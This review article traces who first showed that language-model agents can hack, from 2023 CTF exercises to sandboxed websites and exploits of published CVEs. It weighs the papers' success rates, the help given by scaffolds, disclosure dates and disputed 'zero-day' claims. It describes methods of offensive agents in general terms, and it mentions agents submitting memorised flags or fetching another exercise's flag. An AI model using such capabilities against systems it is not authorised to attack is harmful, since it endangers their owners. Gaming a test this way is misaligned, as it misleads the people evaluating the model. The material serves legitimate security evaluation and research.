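# Who first showed that AI can hack: dating the milestones of security firms, academics, AI developers and safety institutes

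## Who is being compared and how a first is dated

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. If someone connects the model to a command line and runs the commands it writes, it can attack computers by scanning a machine, trying a known weakness, reading the error message and trying again. Researchers have published demonstrations of this since 2023. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 academic papers published between July 2023 and February 2025, and companies and government bodies have published their own demonstrations.

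Several of these groups claim to have been first at something, but such claims are hard to judge when the ability is vague. "AI can hack" could mean that a chatbot solved a classroom puzzle or that a program broke into a bank. Here, a milestone is a hacking ability defined precisely enough to tell whether a demonstration reached it. A group established a milestone if it was the first to reach it publicly. A group that reached it later confirmed it, and a group that did so under harder conditions or with less human help extended it. Confirmation by an independent group on a new target counts for more than a repeat by the original team.

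### Automated hacking before language models

"First" has to mean "first with a language model", because machines were hacking without human help years earlier. On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, which DARPA (2016) described as the first hacking tournament with only machines as players. It was a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a hacking puzzle in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA, and seven systems reached the final. For over eight hours they searched custom software that nobody had analysed before, patched the bugs the organisers had hidden in it, and attacked their opponents' weaknesses. Mayhem, by the Pittsburgh firm ForAllSecure, won. The runner-up, Xandra, found a bug that the designers did not know about, as TechBeacon reported.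 Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and finished last, though according to student slides from Tufts University (a weak source) it was at times ahead of some of them. The machines of that period relied on program analysis and on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Since a machine had already found an unplanned flaw without human help in a 2016 contest, any milestone for language models has to be narrower or harder than that.

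### Four kinds of group

Security firms sell tests, tools and advice to organisations that fear a break-in, so a striking demonstration is also advertising. Occasionally it pays directly, as when ForAllSecure announced in *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* that it would put its $2 million prize into checking software for exploitable bugs.

Academics need to post their papers before a rival team posts the same idea. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers, all of which had appeared as preprints, manuscripts posted before peer review is complete. Happe and Cito list a conference or workshop for only four of them.

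AI developers, the companies that train the models, publish in part to show that they know what their products can do before criminals find out. They also have a commercial motive, since they can sell a model that finds bugs well. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. The dashboard serves both safety and marketing, and the two purposes are hard to separate.

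Safety-motivated groups test AI hacking mainly to judge how dangerous the models are. They include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits with the same purpose, and developers' own dangerous-capability teams. These groups publish to advise governments, so a finding of little ability ought to be as useful to them as an alarming one. But a body that exists to study a danger also has some reason to prefer results that show the danger is there.

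Many teams belong to two categories at once. Google's Big Sleep is a collaboration between Project Zero, a team of professional bug hunters, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind (Google Project Zero, 2024). *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a network-attack system that Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed together. The overlap is older than language models. When ForAllSecure won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, its chief executive, David Brumley, was also a Carnegie Mellon professor and director of the university's security institute (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge*). Developers have the newest models, while universities and security teams have people who know what a serious attack looks like, so they have reason to work together. Where a mixed team was first, both categories share the credit,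 because choosing one would be mostly arbitrary.

### What a demonstration consists of

Most of these demonstrations use an agent: a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a command line, and chooses its own next step. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides such agents into the model, perception (which turns scan results, logs or code into something the model can read), memory, planning, and the tools that carry out actions. In its description, outside software provides everything except the model. This software, called the scaffold, includes the prompts, tools and planners around the model. It can supply part of the skill under test, so a success may be partly due to the engineers who wrote it.

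The target may be a CTF exercise, real software on the researchers' own machine, a cyber range (a network of machines built for rehearsing attacks), or a live system that somebody else operates.

The agent attacks a vulnerability, a flaw that an intruder can use. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A one-day vulnerability is already public but not yet fixed on every system. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in real software that its maintainers do not yet know about. Writers use "zero-day" loosely. Google Cloud defines it as "previously-unknown", which is close to the sense used here, whereas Happe and Cito reserve it for flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. One paper in their review, by Richard Fang and colleagues, has "zero-day" in its title, although its 15 test cases, which may have been new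 to the model, were all already catalogued as CVEs.

Finding a flaw is also a different achievement from exploiting it. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not, and attackers can often use such a bug to take control of the program. A crash shows that the bug exists. An exploit is working input or code that uses the flaw to gain access or control, and writing one can take far more skill than finding the crash.

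### The dates a demonstration can carry

A bug that a model finds in real software has up to five dates: the days when the model found it, the finders reported it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers fixed it, the finders published, and an independent group repeated the result. A CTF result has fewer because there is usually no maintainer to warn. The event date is the day somebody ran the test, found the bug or broke in. The priority date is the day a public document first let outsiders examine the claim.

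The time between discovery and publication depends heavily on disclosure rules. Google Project Zero (2019) gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If users get the fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. A maker that is almost finished can get 14 more days, which makes day 120 the latest possible publication date. Google made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws, and extended the deadline to 216 days. Anthropic has also worked to a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch arrives. Two equally careful teams can therefore publish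 similar discoveries months apart only because they follow different rules.

Some public traces of a discovery appear before the write-up. Since 2025, Google Project Zero has been trying out a policy of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor it has told, without giving the technical details. The team also regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches. That is surely right for users' safety, but the patch date is too early for dating a first, since a patch shows the flaw but not who or what found it.

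Preprints are also difficult to date because their authors keep revising them. *LLMs as Hackers*, whose lead author is Happe, went through five versions between October 2023 and February 2025. The review lists Meta's Llama 3 among the models in that paper, but Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so the results for that model cannot date from 2023. A result therefore dates from the first version that contains it. Later peer review does not change the date. PentestGPT, a program that guides a human tester, appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, so it dates from August 2023.

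An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two teams, Alder and Birch, each use a language model to find an unknown flaw in a different program. Each team publishes 30 days after its flaw is fixed.

| Invented example | Team Alder | Team Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the flaw | 3 March | 12 April |
| Team reports it | 5 March | 13 April |
| Maintainers release a fix | 28 May | 14 April |
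| Team publishes | 27 June | 14 May |
| Another group repeats the result | 20 July | 9 September |

Alder is first by 40 days if they are ranked by event date, but Birch is first by 44 days if they are ranked by priority date. The order changes only because Alder's maintainers took 84 days to produce a fix, while Birch's produced one overnight. Requiring independent replication would put Alder first again.

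The publication date can be unfair, but it is the better default because anyone can look it up. An event date usually rests on the finder's own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and a team that learns of a rival's success has a strong motive to search its old logs for an earlier one. A secret demonstration, for example at an intelligence agency, can't be compared unless someone publishes it. In the following sections, the publication date therefore decides who established a milestone. The event date appears beside it wherever the finders have given one, so that readers can see when it would change the order.

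Cryptography partly solves this problem. Before Anthropic reveals a finding, it publishes a hash of it on a ledger, which held 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute it, and nobody can in practice construct a second document with the same hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that once the disclosure window closes, an outsider can download the original record, compute its hash and compare it with the one on the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact text by the time the hash appeared. It does not prove the date printed next to the hash, which Anthropic takes from its own records and warns can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An old copy of the ledger would help an outsider check when the hash was listed. Nobody else can examine the finding until the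 reveal, so the hash supports an event date, but the priority date remains the day of the reveal.

### Four questions for every claim

*Was the target real?* All the test sets that Happe and Cito reviewed consisted of isolated challenges with no live opponent, and all but two had the model attack single machines. On real networks, an exploit may work only some of the time or crash the machine it was meant to open, and defensive software may react in ways that researchers disable to keep an experiment controlled. A target can be real without being live, however. A new flaw in a widely used program is a real flaw even if researchers found it on their own computer and nobody has broken into anything.

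Whether a flaw counts as unknown depends on whether the question is about the model or the software's maintainers. Public exercises and their solutions eventually end up in training data, so a model may recall an answer that it appears to work out. Some teams guard against this by choosing CVEs published after the model's training data ends, but Happe and Cito point out that this works only if no earlier write-up or exploit was in circulation. For real software, the test is whether the maintainers already knew. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the Claude models' findings by 2 November 2026 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid, but Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if somebody had already reported it. The figure therefore measures how many of the bugs are real and gives little indication of how many are new.

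*How much did humans or the scaffold do?* PentestGPT relies on a person to give instructions and feedback at each stage, while in a closed loop the model's commands go straight to the target and the output comes straight back. Much of the work falls between these, and the help can be easy to miss. Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, has an optional mode that asks the model a series of questions, such as which files contain the account credentials. Happe and Cito object that this guides the model and so changes the performance it is supposed to measure. They are right, and a score from that mode is weaker evidence of autonomy than one without it. Humans can also contribute after the discovery. Before Anthropic told Mozilla about the first bug a Claude model found in its Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest release and two more then validated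 it. Such checks don't weaken the claim that the model found the bug, but they do count against any claim that it handled the whole job alone.

Outsiders can often check academic work only partly. Of six test sets built by research teams, Happe and Cito found that one was public, others could rebuild two from a list of CVEs, and three came with only rough categories of attack. Commercial puzzle sites do not publish building instructions, and at least one keeps its retired machines for paying members. Discoveries in real software are easier to check in one respect, because the maintainers have to agree that there is something to fix, but outsiders may still have to take the finder's word for how the model got there. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November 2026, 3,225 went directly to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. The firms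 that reviewed the rest were working for Anthropic. VulnCheck, an outside security company, examined Anthropic's ledger of findings nearly three weeks after its launch and complained that ten were still sealed past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic has revealed dozens more findings since then, but the complaint was fair, because outsiders cannot test a sealed finding. A claim based on one may well be true, but a later demonstration of the same ability that others can repeat is better evidence that language models have it.

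## Solving hacking exercises and breaking into test websites

Practice targets were the obvious place to start because they contain deliberate flaws and success is easy to check. A language model solves a hacking exercise if it takes control of a deliberately vulnerable machine, or retrieves a hidden flag, while a program rather than a person runs its commands. It breaks into a test website if it does the same to a site that researchers have built with a flaw, without being told which flaw to look for. Academics were the first to do both, solving a hacking exercise in 2023 and breaking into a test website in February 2024, although OpenAI had already published tests of GPT-4's hacking skills. The exact date in 2023 is open to dispute.

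### Practice machines in 2023

In *Getting pwn'd by AI* (August 2023), Happe and Cito connected GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT, to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. The model started with an ordinary user's login and had to gain access to root, the account that controls the whole machine. A short script described the situation to the model, asked for one command, ran it and included the output in the next request, repeating this loop without limit. Happe and Cito chose the target and the goal, but nobody edited the model's commands or decided what it should try next.

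Happe and Cito ran the script some tens of times and report that it "routinely" gained root, but they give no success rate. Usually the model listed the programs that an ordinary user may run with administrator rights and then misused one of them. It also requested a list of a second kind of privileged program but did not use it, which they took as a sign of weak multi-step planning in either the script or the model. Runs varied a good deal. Now and then the model proposed running a file that did not exist, probably because write-ups in its training data mention a file of that name. Happe, who had more than ten years' experience as a professional tester, found it "eerie" to watch such a simple loop reach root, but he and Cito attributed the commands to pattern-matching rather than a deep understanding of Linux.

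This evidence is thin by later standards because it comes from one machine, has no success rate, and involves the kind of weaknesses that any training course covers. It still meets the definition, and the code is public, so anyone can rerun the test.

Later the same month, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested models on harder targets in *PentestGPT*, but kept a person in the loop. They collected 13 practice machines from the hacking sites HackTheBox and VulnHub and divided the work on them into 182 steps. Certified penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, typed in whatever the model proposed and reported the output. They were told not to correct the model, even when they saw a clear error. GPT-4 on its own fully broke into five of the 13 machines, Google's Bard into two and GPT-3.5 into one. No model broke into a hard machine. The models failed most often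 because they lost track of what they had found earlier.

The PentestGPT tool addresses that weakness by splitting the work among separate model sessions. One maintains a tree of finished and unfinished tasks, another turns the next task into commands, and a third condenses long outputs. Using GPT-4, it solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones. Deng and colleagues also tried it on ten machines that were then live challenges on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each. Their machine-by-machine results show success on five, although the introduction gives four and the total under the results is six. In picoMini, a CTF competition, the tool solved nine of 21 puzzles, which would have placed it 24th among 248 teams. All these figures come from the June 2024 revision, so the August 2023 date applies only to those already in the first version.

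The subtitle overstates PentestGPT's autonomy by calling it "automatic". The testers corrected instructions valid only for another version of a tool, and they used their own expertise to operate programs with graphical interfaces. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) adds that in a demonstration on one HackTheBox machine, PentestGPT's author worked out unaided that a firewall was making a tool fail. The five machines that GPT-4 solved under the strict rules come close to the milestone, but a person still ran every command. Deng and colleagues established that a language model can guide a skilled person through a whole practice machine.

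The dispute about who was first concerns *InterCode*, a paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues that first appeared in June 2023. It presents a framework for testing models on coding tasks in which the model runs a command, sees the result and tries again. One part of the framework, InterCode-CTF, has 100 exercises from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. For each exercise the model gets a short description, some files and a sealed-off Linux environment, and a program checks the flag it submits. The paper includes a worked example of GPT-4 solving an exercise that involves attacking a compiled program.

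If the June version already contained that example, GPT-4 had solved a hacking exercise unaided before Happe and Cito published. The October 2023 revision puts the number of exercises at 100 in one passage and four in another, which looks like a leftover from an earlier version with a four-task trial set. A later team that worked with InterCode-CTF dates the exercise set's release to August 2023, the month of Happe and Cito's paper. It is safest to say that academics reached the milestone between June and August 2023, and that Happe and Cito have the clearest claim because they described repeated successes, while Yang and colleagues printed one.

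A few months later, a workshop paper by several of the same authors reported the first success rate for an unaided model on a large set of exercises. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. It solved 20 of 33 in general skills and both web exercises, but only four of 19 in cryptography. It failed all four exercises in attacking compiled programs, the category the worked example belongs to. Perhaps the authors sorted that exercise differently, or GPT-4 could solve it on only some runs.

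An outside team at MIT provided confirmation in October 2023. In *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*, Moskal, Laney and colleagues (2023) set GPT-3.5-turbo against Metasploitable 2, a training machine from the security firm Rapid7 with weaknesses in many of its services. (A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools.) Their agent started outside the machine, so its task covered more of an attack than Happe and Cito's. At each step the model chose a stage of the attack, wrote a command for it and summarised the outcome to inform its next decision. It scanned the machine, identified a file-transfer program with a well-known backdoor, gained root access and packed system files into an archive, but never managed to send the archive out. The researchers had also limited this last stage to files that exist on every Linux system, because the model repeatedly failed to find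 its way around the directories.

To test the extent of the model's knowledge, they then exposed ten services one at a time and gave the model ten attempts at each. It gained access in 51 of the 100 attempts, succeeding every time against two services and never against four others, one of which had no flaw to find. Moskal and colleagues call the demonstration primitive and note that a novice could find the same attack with a web search. Their agent did the novice's work of finding the commands, adjusting them and interpreting the output. Another team had got the same kind of result on a different machine, from a harder starting point.

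### Test websites

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, published by Fang, Bindu and colleagues in February 2024, tested AI on websites rather than machines. The team, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), built sandboxed sites with working databases and tested 15 flaws in them. The easiest included SQL injection, in which a visitor enters database commands into a form. One of the hardest required the attacker to plant content that would make an administrator's browser change the administrator's password. The agent had a browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents on web hacking. The researchers encouraged it to be creative and to drop approaches that failed, but gave it no hint about which flaw a site contained. Each attempt ended after ten minutes.

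With GPT-4, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, and it succeeded in 42.7% of all attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited only one flaw, a SQL injection, and eight openly available models exploited none. The best of these, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not adapt to the site's responses. Fang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's attack cost just under $10 per website, including failures, compared with about $80 for a human analyst, and warn that both numbers are rough.

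The headline figure of 11 out of 15 counts every attack that worked at least once in five attempts. Fang and colleagues justify this by saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable as long as nobody notices the failures, but four failed attacks could alert a watchful administrator. Three of the 11 attacks worked only once in five attempts. The agent succeeded every time with two textbook attacks, and Fang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen many examples of both in training. The team also built the test sites and assigned the difficulty ratings itself.

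A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot repeat the test from the published paper, so they have to trust the team's result. For understandable safety reasons, the team withheld its full prompt and the identity of its six documents, though it offered to share details with researchers who asked. The withheld material mattered, because GPT-4's success rate fell from 73% to 13% when the team removed both the documents and the detailed instructions. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), by Happe and Cito's group, compares research prototypes partly on whether their prompts are public and whether others can reproduce them, and it describes the documents in the Illinois group's follow-up work as undisclosed.

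The team also tested its agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. GPT-4 found one flaw, a type that lets an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. Fang and colleagues kept the site's name secret because they could not reach its owner, so nobody else can check this finding either. They describe their results as probably "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models". This seems to contradict their remark that the flaw did no concrete harm, because the site recorded no personal information.

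Fang and colleagues also somewhat overstated the novelty of their study. They said they knew of no earlier work that systematically studied agents attacking computers by themselves, but Happe and Cito's paper and the MIT paper had both appeared in 2023, and GPT-4 had already solved the two web exercises in InterCode-CTF. Their study was new in covering 15 kinds of flaw and in giving the agent no clue, and on those terms it did establish the website milestone. Two months later, the same group's *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) said that recent work on autonomous hacking had covered only "toy" capture-the-flag exercises. That description seems to include the websites in their own earlier study. The new paper turned to real, published flaws.

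Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has paid for much research on the dangers of AI, shares the credit for the website study because it funded part of it.

### What developers and safety bodies published

OpenAI had written about GPT-4's hacking ability five months before Happe and Cito posted their paper. It released the model in March 2023 with a system card, a developer's description of a model's risks and the tests it has undergone. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to take in at once, but that it did poorly at building exploits for them. The system card is the earliest relevant document from any of the four groups, but it doesn't establish either milestone because it describes help with parts of the job and no exercise that the model solved from start to finish.

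In March 2024, Google DeepMind published results from a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 exercises from InterCode-CTF, fewer than GPT-4 had solved the year before. DeepMind's team is safety-motivated in the sense used here. Its paper did not extend what models had been shown to do, but it showed that a second developer's model could solve such exercises. Readers could also take the low score as reassurance about models' abilities.

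Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI, showed in December 2024 that this reassurance was fragile. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) began with an agent much like the original InterCode one, which allowed ten commands per exercise. In a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises that they considered solvable. They then made several ordinary changes. They had the model write down a thought before each command, let it see its full history, installed tools that it had tried to use and raised the limit to 30 commands. They also had a stronger OpenAI model, o1-preview, draw up a plan partway through, and let the agent start afresh up to five times. The improved agent solved 81 of the 85. Removing or weakening one component at a time reduced the number solved by between two and ten, so no single change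 explains the gain.

| Results on InterCode-CTF | Published | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original agent | late 2023 | 40 of 100 |
| Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind's tests | March 2024 | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools | September 2024 | 72 of 100 |
| GPT-4o with o1-preview planning, up to five attempts | December 2024 | 81 of 85 |

The totals differ because each team excluded different exercises. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade dropped 15, twelve of them because they needed web pages that were no longer available. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) left out ten. Counting Palisade's 15 dropped exercises as failures lowers its score from 95% to 81%, compared with EnIGMA's 72%. Palisade still scores well above DeepMind after this correction, although the two teams used different models as well as different agents.

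The models may also have memorised some answers. Palisade's researchers noticed that a GPT-3.5 agent, when stuck, sometimes submitted flags belonging to other exercises. They therefore asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, though seven of those were probably easy to guess. In one case, an agent working on one exercise went to the web address from another and returned with that exercise's flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's training data probably contained part of the set, and suggested that this might explain why GPT models had done better than Gemini. The same concern applies to GPT-4's 40 exercises in 2023. But memorisation can't easily explain the rise from 26 to 81, since GPT-4o had the same training throughout.

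Models had solved hacking exercises before Palisade's work, and EnIGMA had solved most of this high-school set three months earlier. Palisade then solved nearly all of the exercises that it counted as solvable, with a scaffold that any competent programmer could have built. The set is no longer a useful test for the leading models, but *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for small models that run on a user's own computer.

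The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first results in May 2024. Several of the unnamed models it tested could solve simple exercises for high-school students but struggled with exercises for university students. This independent confirmation from a government body, using its own exercises, came about nine months after the first academic papers.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could complete apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year of experience. But the report covers models released up to October 2025, so it cannot have appeared until two years after the 2023 papers and does not give the institute an earlier priority date.

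The event date doesn't show that AISI was first either. AISI began testing in November 2023, when all the academic papers from that year described above, including the workshop paper, were already public. "2023" may refer to the year a model was released, not the year it was tested, because AISI tests old models retrospectively and its chart of easier exercises includes models dating back to November 2022. The models' skill was also modest, since in early 2024 they succeeded at apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time, compared with 50% when AISI wrote the report. The 2023 date is useful evidence of what models of that period could sometimes do, and it agrees with what the academics had found.

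### Exercises in 2026

AISI has since moved to much harder exercises. Its expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of human experience, and no model completed one before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73% of the time. That figure averages five runs per task, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The budget is 20 times larger than the one for AISI's easier exercises, so the progress since 2023 comes partly from more computing and partly from better models. AISI keeps its tasks private, which prevents them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. AISI has a clear claim to priority, at least in documenting when models began to complete expert-level tasks. It notes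 that such exercises test skills in isolation, and it has built simulated networks to test longer attacks.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared agents with people on the same exercises. In its earlier study, novices and technically skilled participants had up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave those challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a Claude model run commands. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

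Two changes between the studies could explain the contrast. The models were newer, and they ran commands themselves instead of advising someone who did. RAND's results don't show how much each change contributed, though the 2024 experiments on InterCode-CTF suggest that running commands makes a large difference. The title also goes slightly beyond the evidence, since RAND's own researchers ran the agents and no novices took part in the repeat. In at least one case, a model built on the progress that a different model had already made against the same target, so its time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about how attackers might exploit a half-repaired system.

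## Exploiting published vulnerabilities

Flaws in ordinary software are accidents, unlike those in practice targets. Once somebody reports one, its public CVE entry usually describes it in a few sentences. An attacker who wants to use the flaw before everyone has installed the fix must turn that description into a working attack. In the strong form of this milestone, a language model does so without human help, working from the description alone. In the weak form, it may also look up whatever others have published about the flaw, including finished exploits. In April 2024, the University of Illinois group that had broken into test websites two months earlier announced that GPT-4 could exploit one-day vulnerabilities. The announcement's wording suggested the strong form, but the group's evidence supports only the weak one.

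### Fifteen flaws and a short program

Richard Fang and three colleagues chose only flaws in open-source software, which they could install themselves. They favoured flaws that were recent or often cited in other academic papers, and dropped many that they could not reproduce because the description was vague or the packaged software was broken. This left fifteen. Most were familiar kinds of web bug, some in obscure programs and others in software as popular as WordPress, but the set also included flaws in a Python library and in a tool for managing containers, the sealed packages in which much server software runs. Eleven became public after 6 November 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended. One, an attack on online shops called ACIDRain, has no CVE number. Two academics described it in 2017, so the term "one-day" fits it poorly.

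The agent was a short program that let GPT-4 browse the target, run terminal commands, write code and consult web search results. For ACIDRain, it had to find the shop's checkout page, place a test order, record the details the order form needed, then write and run a program that exploited the shop's timing.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when its prompt included the CVE description. It failed on a site whose JavaScript menus it could not operate and on a flaw whose advisory was written in Chinese. GPT-3.5, several openly available models and two well-known security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Because the tools cannot read a description, the fair comparison is with GPT-4's result without one, which was a single flaw (7%).

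Fang and his co-authors concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Without a description of the flaw, GPT-4 would try several variations of one kind of attack but fail to switch to another. They suggested that splitting the work among several agents might help.

The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts, so they offered these only on request. They also did not publish the agent's code or output. Other researchers could rebuild most of the targets, since the paper names the flaws, but they could not rerun the agent or read a transcript to see whether GPT-4 had worked out an attack or copied one from a web page.

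### Rohlf's rebuttal

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, focused on that last question in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a reply he published on his own site on 21 April 2024. He had already criticised the group's earlier study there in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). On 22 April Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, posted a link to the reply on Dailydave, a security mailing list, which independently confirms the date.

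Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. All were simple, and most were a few lines long. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to each exploit in the flaw's entry, and in many cases that link was the first Google result. The group's diagram of its agent included web search. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had probably fetched the exploits and run them. He thought the experiment demonstrated an "intelligent scanner and crawler", a legitimate use of GPT-4, but did not show that GPT-4 could write exploits.

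The group's paper supports his main point. It argues that GPT-4 wasn't relying on memory, because the flaws it exploited in the Python library and the container tool became public after its training ended. That rules out recall, but a model with web search can still read write-ups published after its training. The fall in GPT-4's success rate from 87% to 7% without the vulnerability descriptions doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4 would have done much worse without them whether it was working out the attacks itself or searching for write-ups.

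Rohlf proposed testing the two explanations by giving GPT-4 the description without internet access. He tried this himself, apparently with the container flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits supply. This proves little, since it was one attempt at one flaw. Rohlf also seems to have put the problem to GPT-4 directly, whereas an agent with a terminal and a live target can try different values until one works.

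Rohlf goes too far in places. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 flaws and he found exploits for 11, so it succeeded on at least two for which he had found none. (ACIDRain may be one of these, and its discoverers had described the attack in print.) Retrieval alone also doesn't explain why the other models scored zero, assuming that the group gave them the same tools. A link to a working exploit only helps a model that can adapt it to the target's address, login page and error messages. Rohlf wants to reserve the term "autonomous hacking" for inventing exploits, but many human intruders never invent one.

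In April 2024, academics showed that a language-model agent could exploit a recent flaw in real software without human guidance. The agent had the flaw's public description and could search the web, and it ran its attack against a copy of the software. The MIT agent of October 2023 had already used a well-known backdoor in a real file-transfer program on a training machine, so MIT was first by six months if the flaw doesn't have to be newer than the model's training.

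### "Zero-day" flaws that already had CVE numbers

Within two months, the Illinois group acted on its own suggestion about using several agents. In June 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues divided the work among copies of GPT-4 in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. One copy explored the website and drew up a plan, a second managed the team, and six carried out the attacks. Of those six, four each specialised in one kind of web attack, one operated the ZAP scanner, and one was a generalist. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents they had collected by hand from the web.

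The team attacked 15 web flaws without any description of them. It exploited eight of them (53%) at least once in five attempts, and a third of all attempts succeeded. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions did 2.7 times worse over five attempts, which works out at three flaws. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none. Much of the gain came from the scaffold. Without the documents, or with one generic agent in place of the specialists, the success rate per attempt fell to about a quarter.

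The title of this paper has misled people. Its list has 14 flaws, although the text says 15, and all of them had CVE numbers and were published between 1 February and 15 May 2024. The software's maintainers knew about these flaws, so this report does not count them as zero-days. Fang and colleagues use the term in two other ways. Their abstract applies it to flaws "unknown to the agent ahead of time", and their background section to flaws unknown to whoever runs the system. Their experiment fits only the first definition. They chose flaws newer than GPT-4's training data, withheld the descriptions and made sure by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up.

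This is a sound test of rediscovery, which is easier than discovery because the researchers had picked programs that they knew to contain an exploitable web flaw with a clear trigger. Someone who searches a program for unknown flaws can't be sure there is anything to find. In at least one case the agents also had a valid login for the site. On one run against that site, a specialist agent exploited a flaw of the right type that was not the one in the CVE entry. That run is the closest the study comes to finding something new, though Fang and colleagues' account of it leaves open whether anyone had reported the flaw before.

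*AutoPentest* (2025) notes that "zero-day" usually refers only to flaws that are not publicly known. But the paper it corrects kept its title when a computational-linguistics conference published it in 2026, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still describes that paper's targets as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

One comparison in the June paper bears on Rohlf's objection. Fang and colleagues also tested their April agent on the new flaws and gave it descriptions of them. The team of agents came within a factor of 1.4 of its performance, so the April agent must have exploited roughly 11 of the 15. If it too had no access to write-ups, that would be good evidence for the strong form of the milestone. But the statement about searches appears in their description of the new specialists and may not cover the older agent.

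### CVE-Bench and the trouble with scores

In March 2025, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), from the same university, published a larger test, *CVE-Bench*. They rebuilt 40 web flaws that had become public between 1 May and 14 June 2024, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Rebuilding each one took 5 to 24 hours. An agent succeeded if it achieved one of eight results, such as reading a secret table in the database or logging in as the administrator, and a program in the target checked for these. The agent received either the official description of the flaw (the one-day setting) or no description (the "zero-day" setting, though the flaws were again already in the catalogue).

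The scores were far below 87%. According to the paper's results section and conclusion, the best agents using GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without descriptions and 25% with them, but the introduction gives 13% for the setting *with* descriptions. *CyberEvolver* (2026) later listed 10% without and 12.5% (five of 40 flaws) with. Whichever figure is right, a newer model than the one that had exploited 13 of 15 flaws the year before failed to exploit most of the critical flaws from one six-week period. The comparison is rough because the agents and the rules differed, but it supports Rohlf's suspicion that the original 15 were easy. The strongest system with descriptions was an updated version of the June 2024 team, to which Zhu and colleagues had added an existing tool that automates SQL injection. An agent built for capture-the-flag exercises exploited only one flaw (2.5%).

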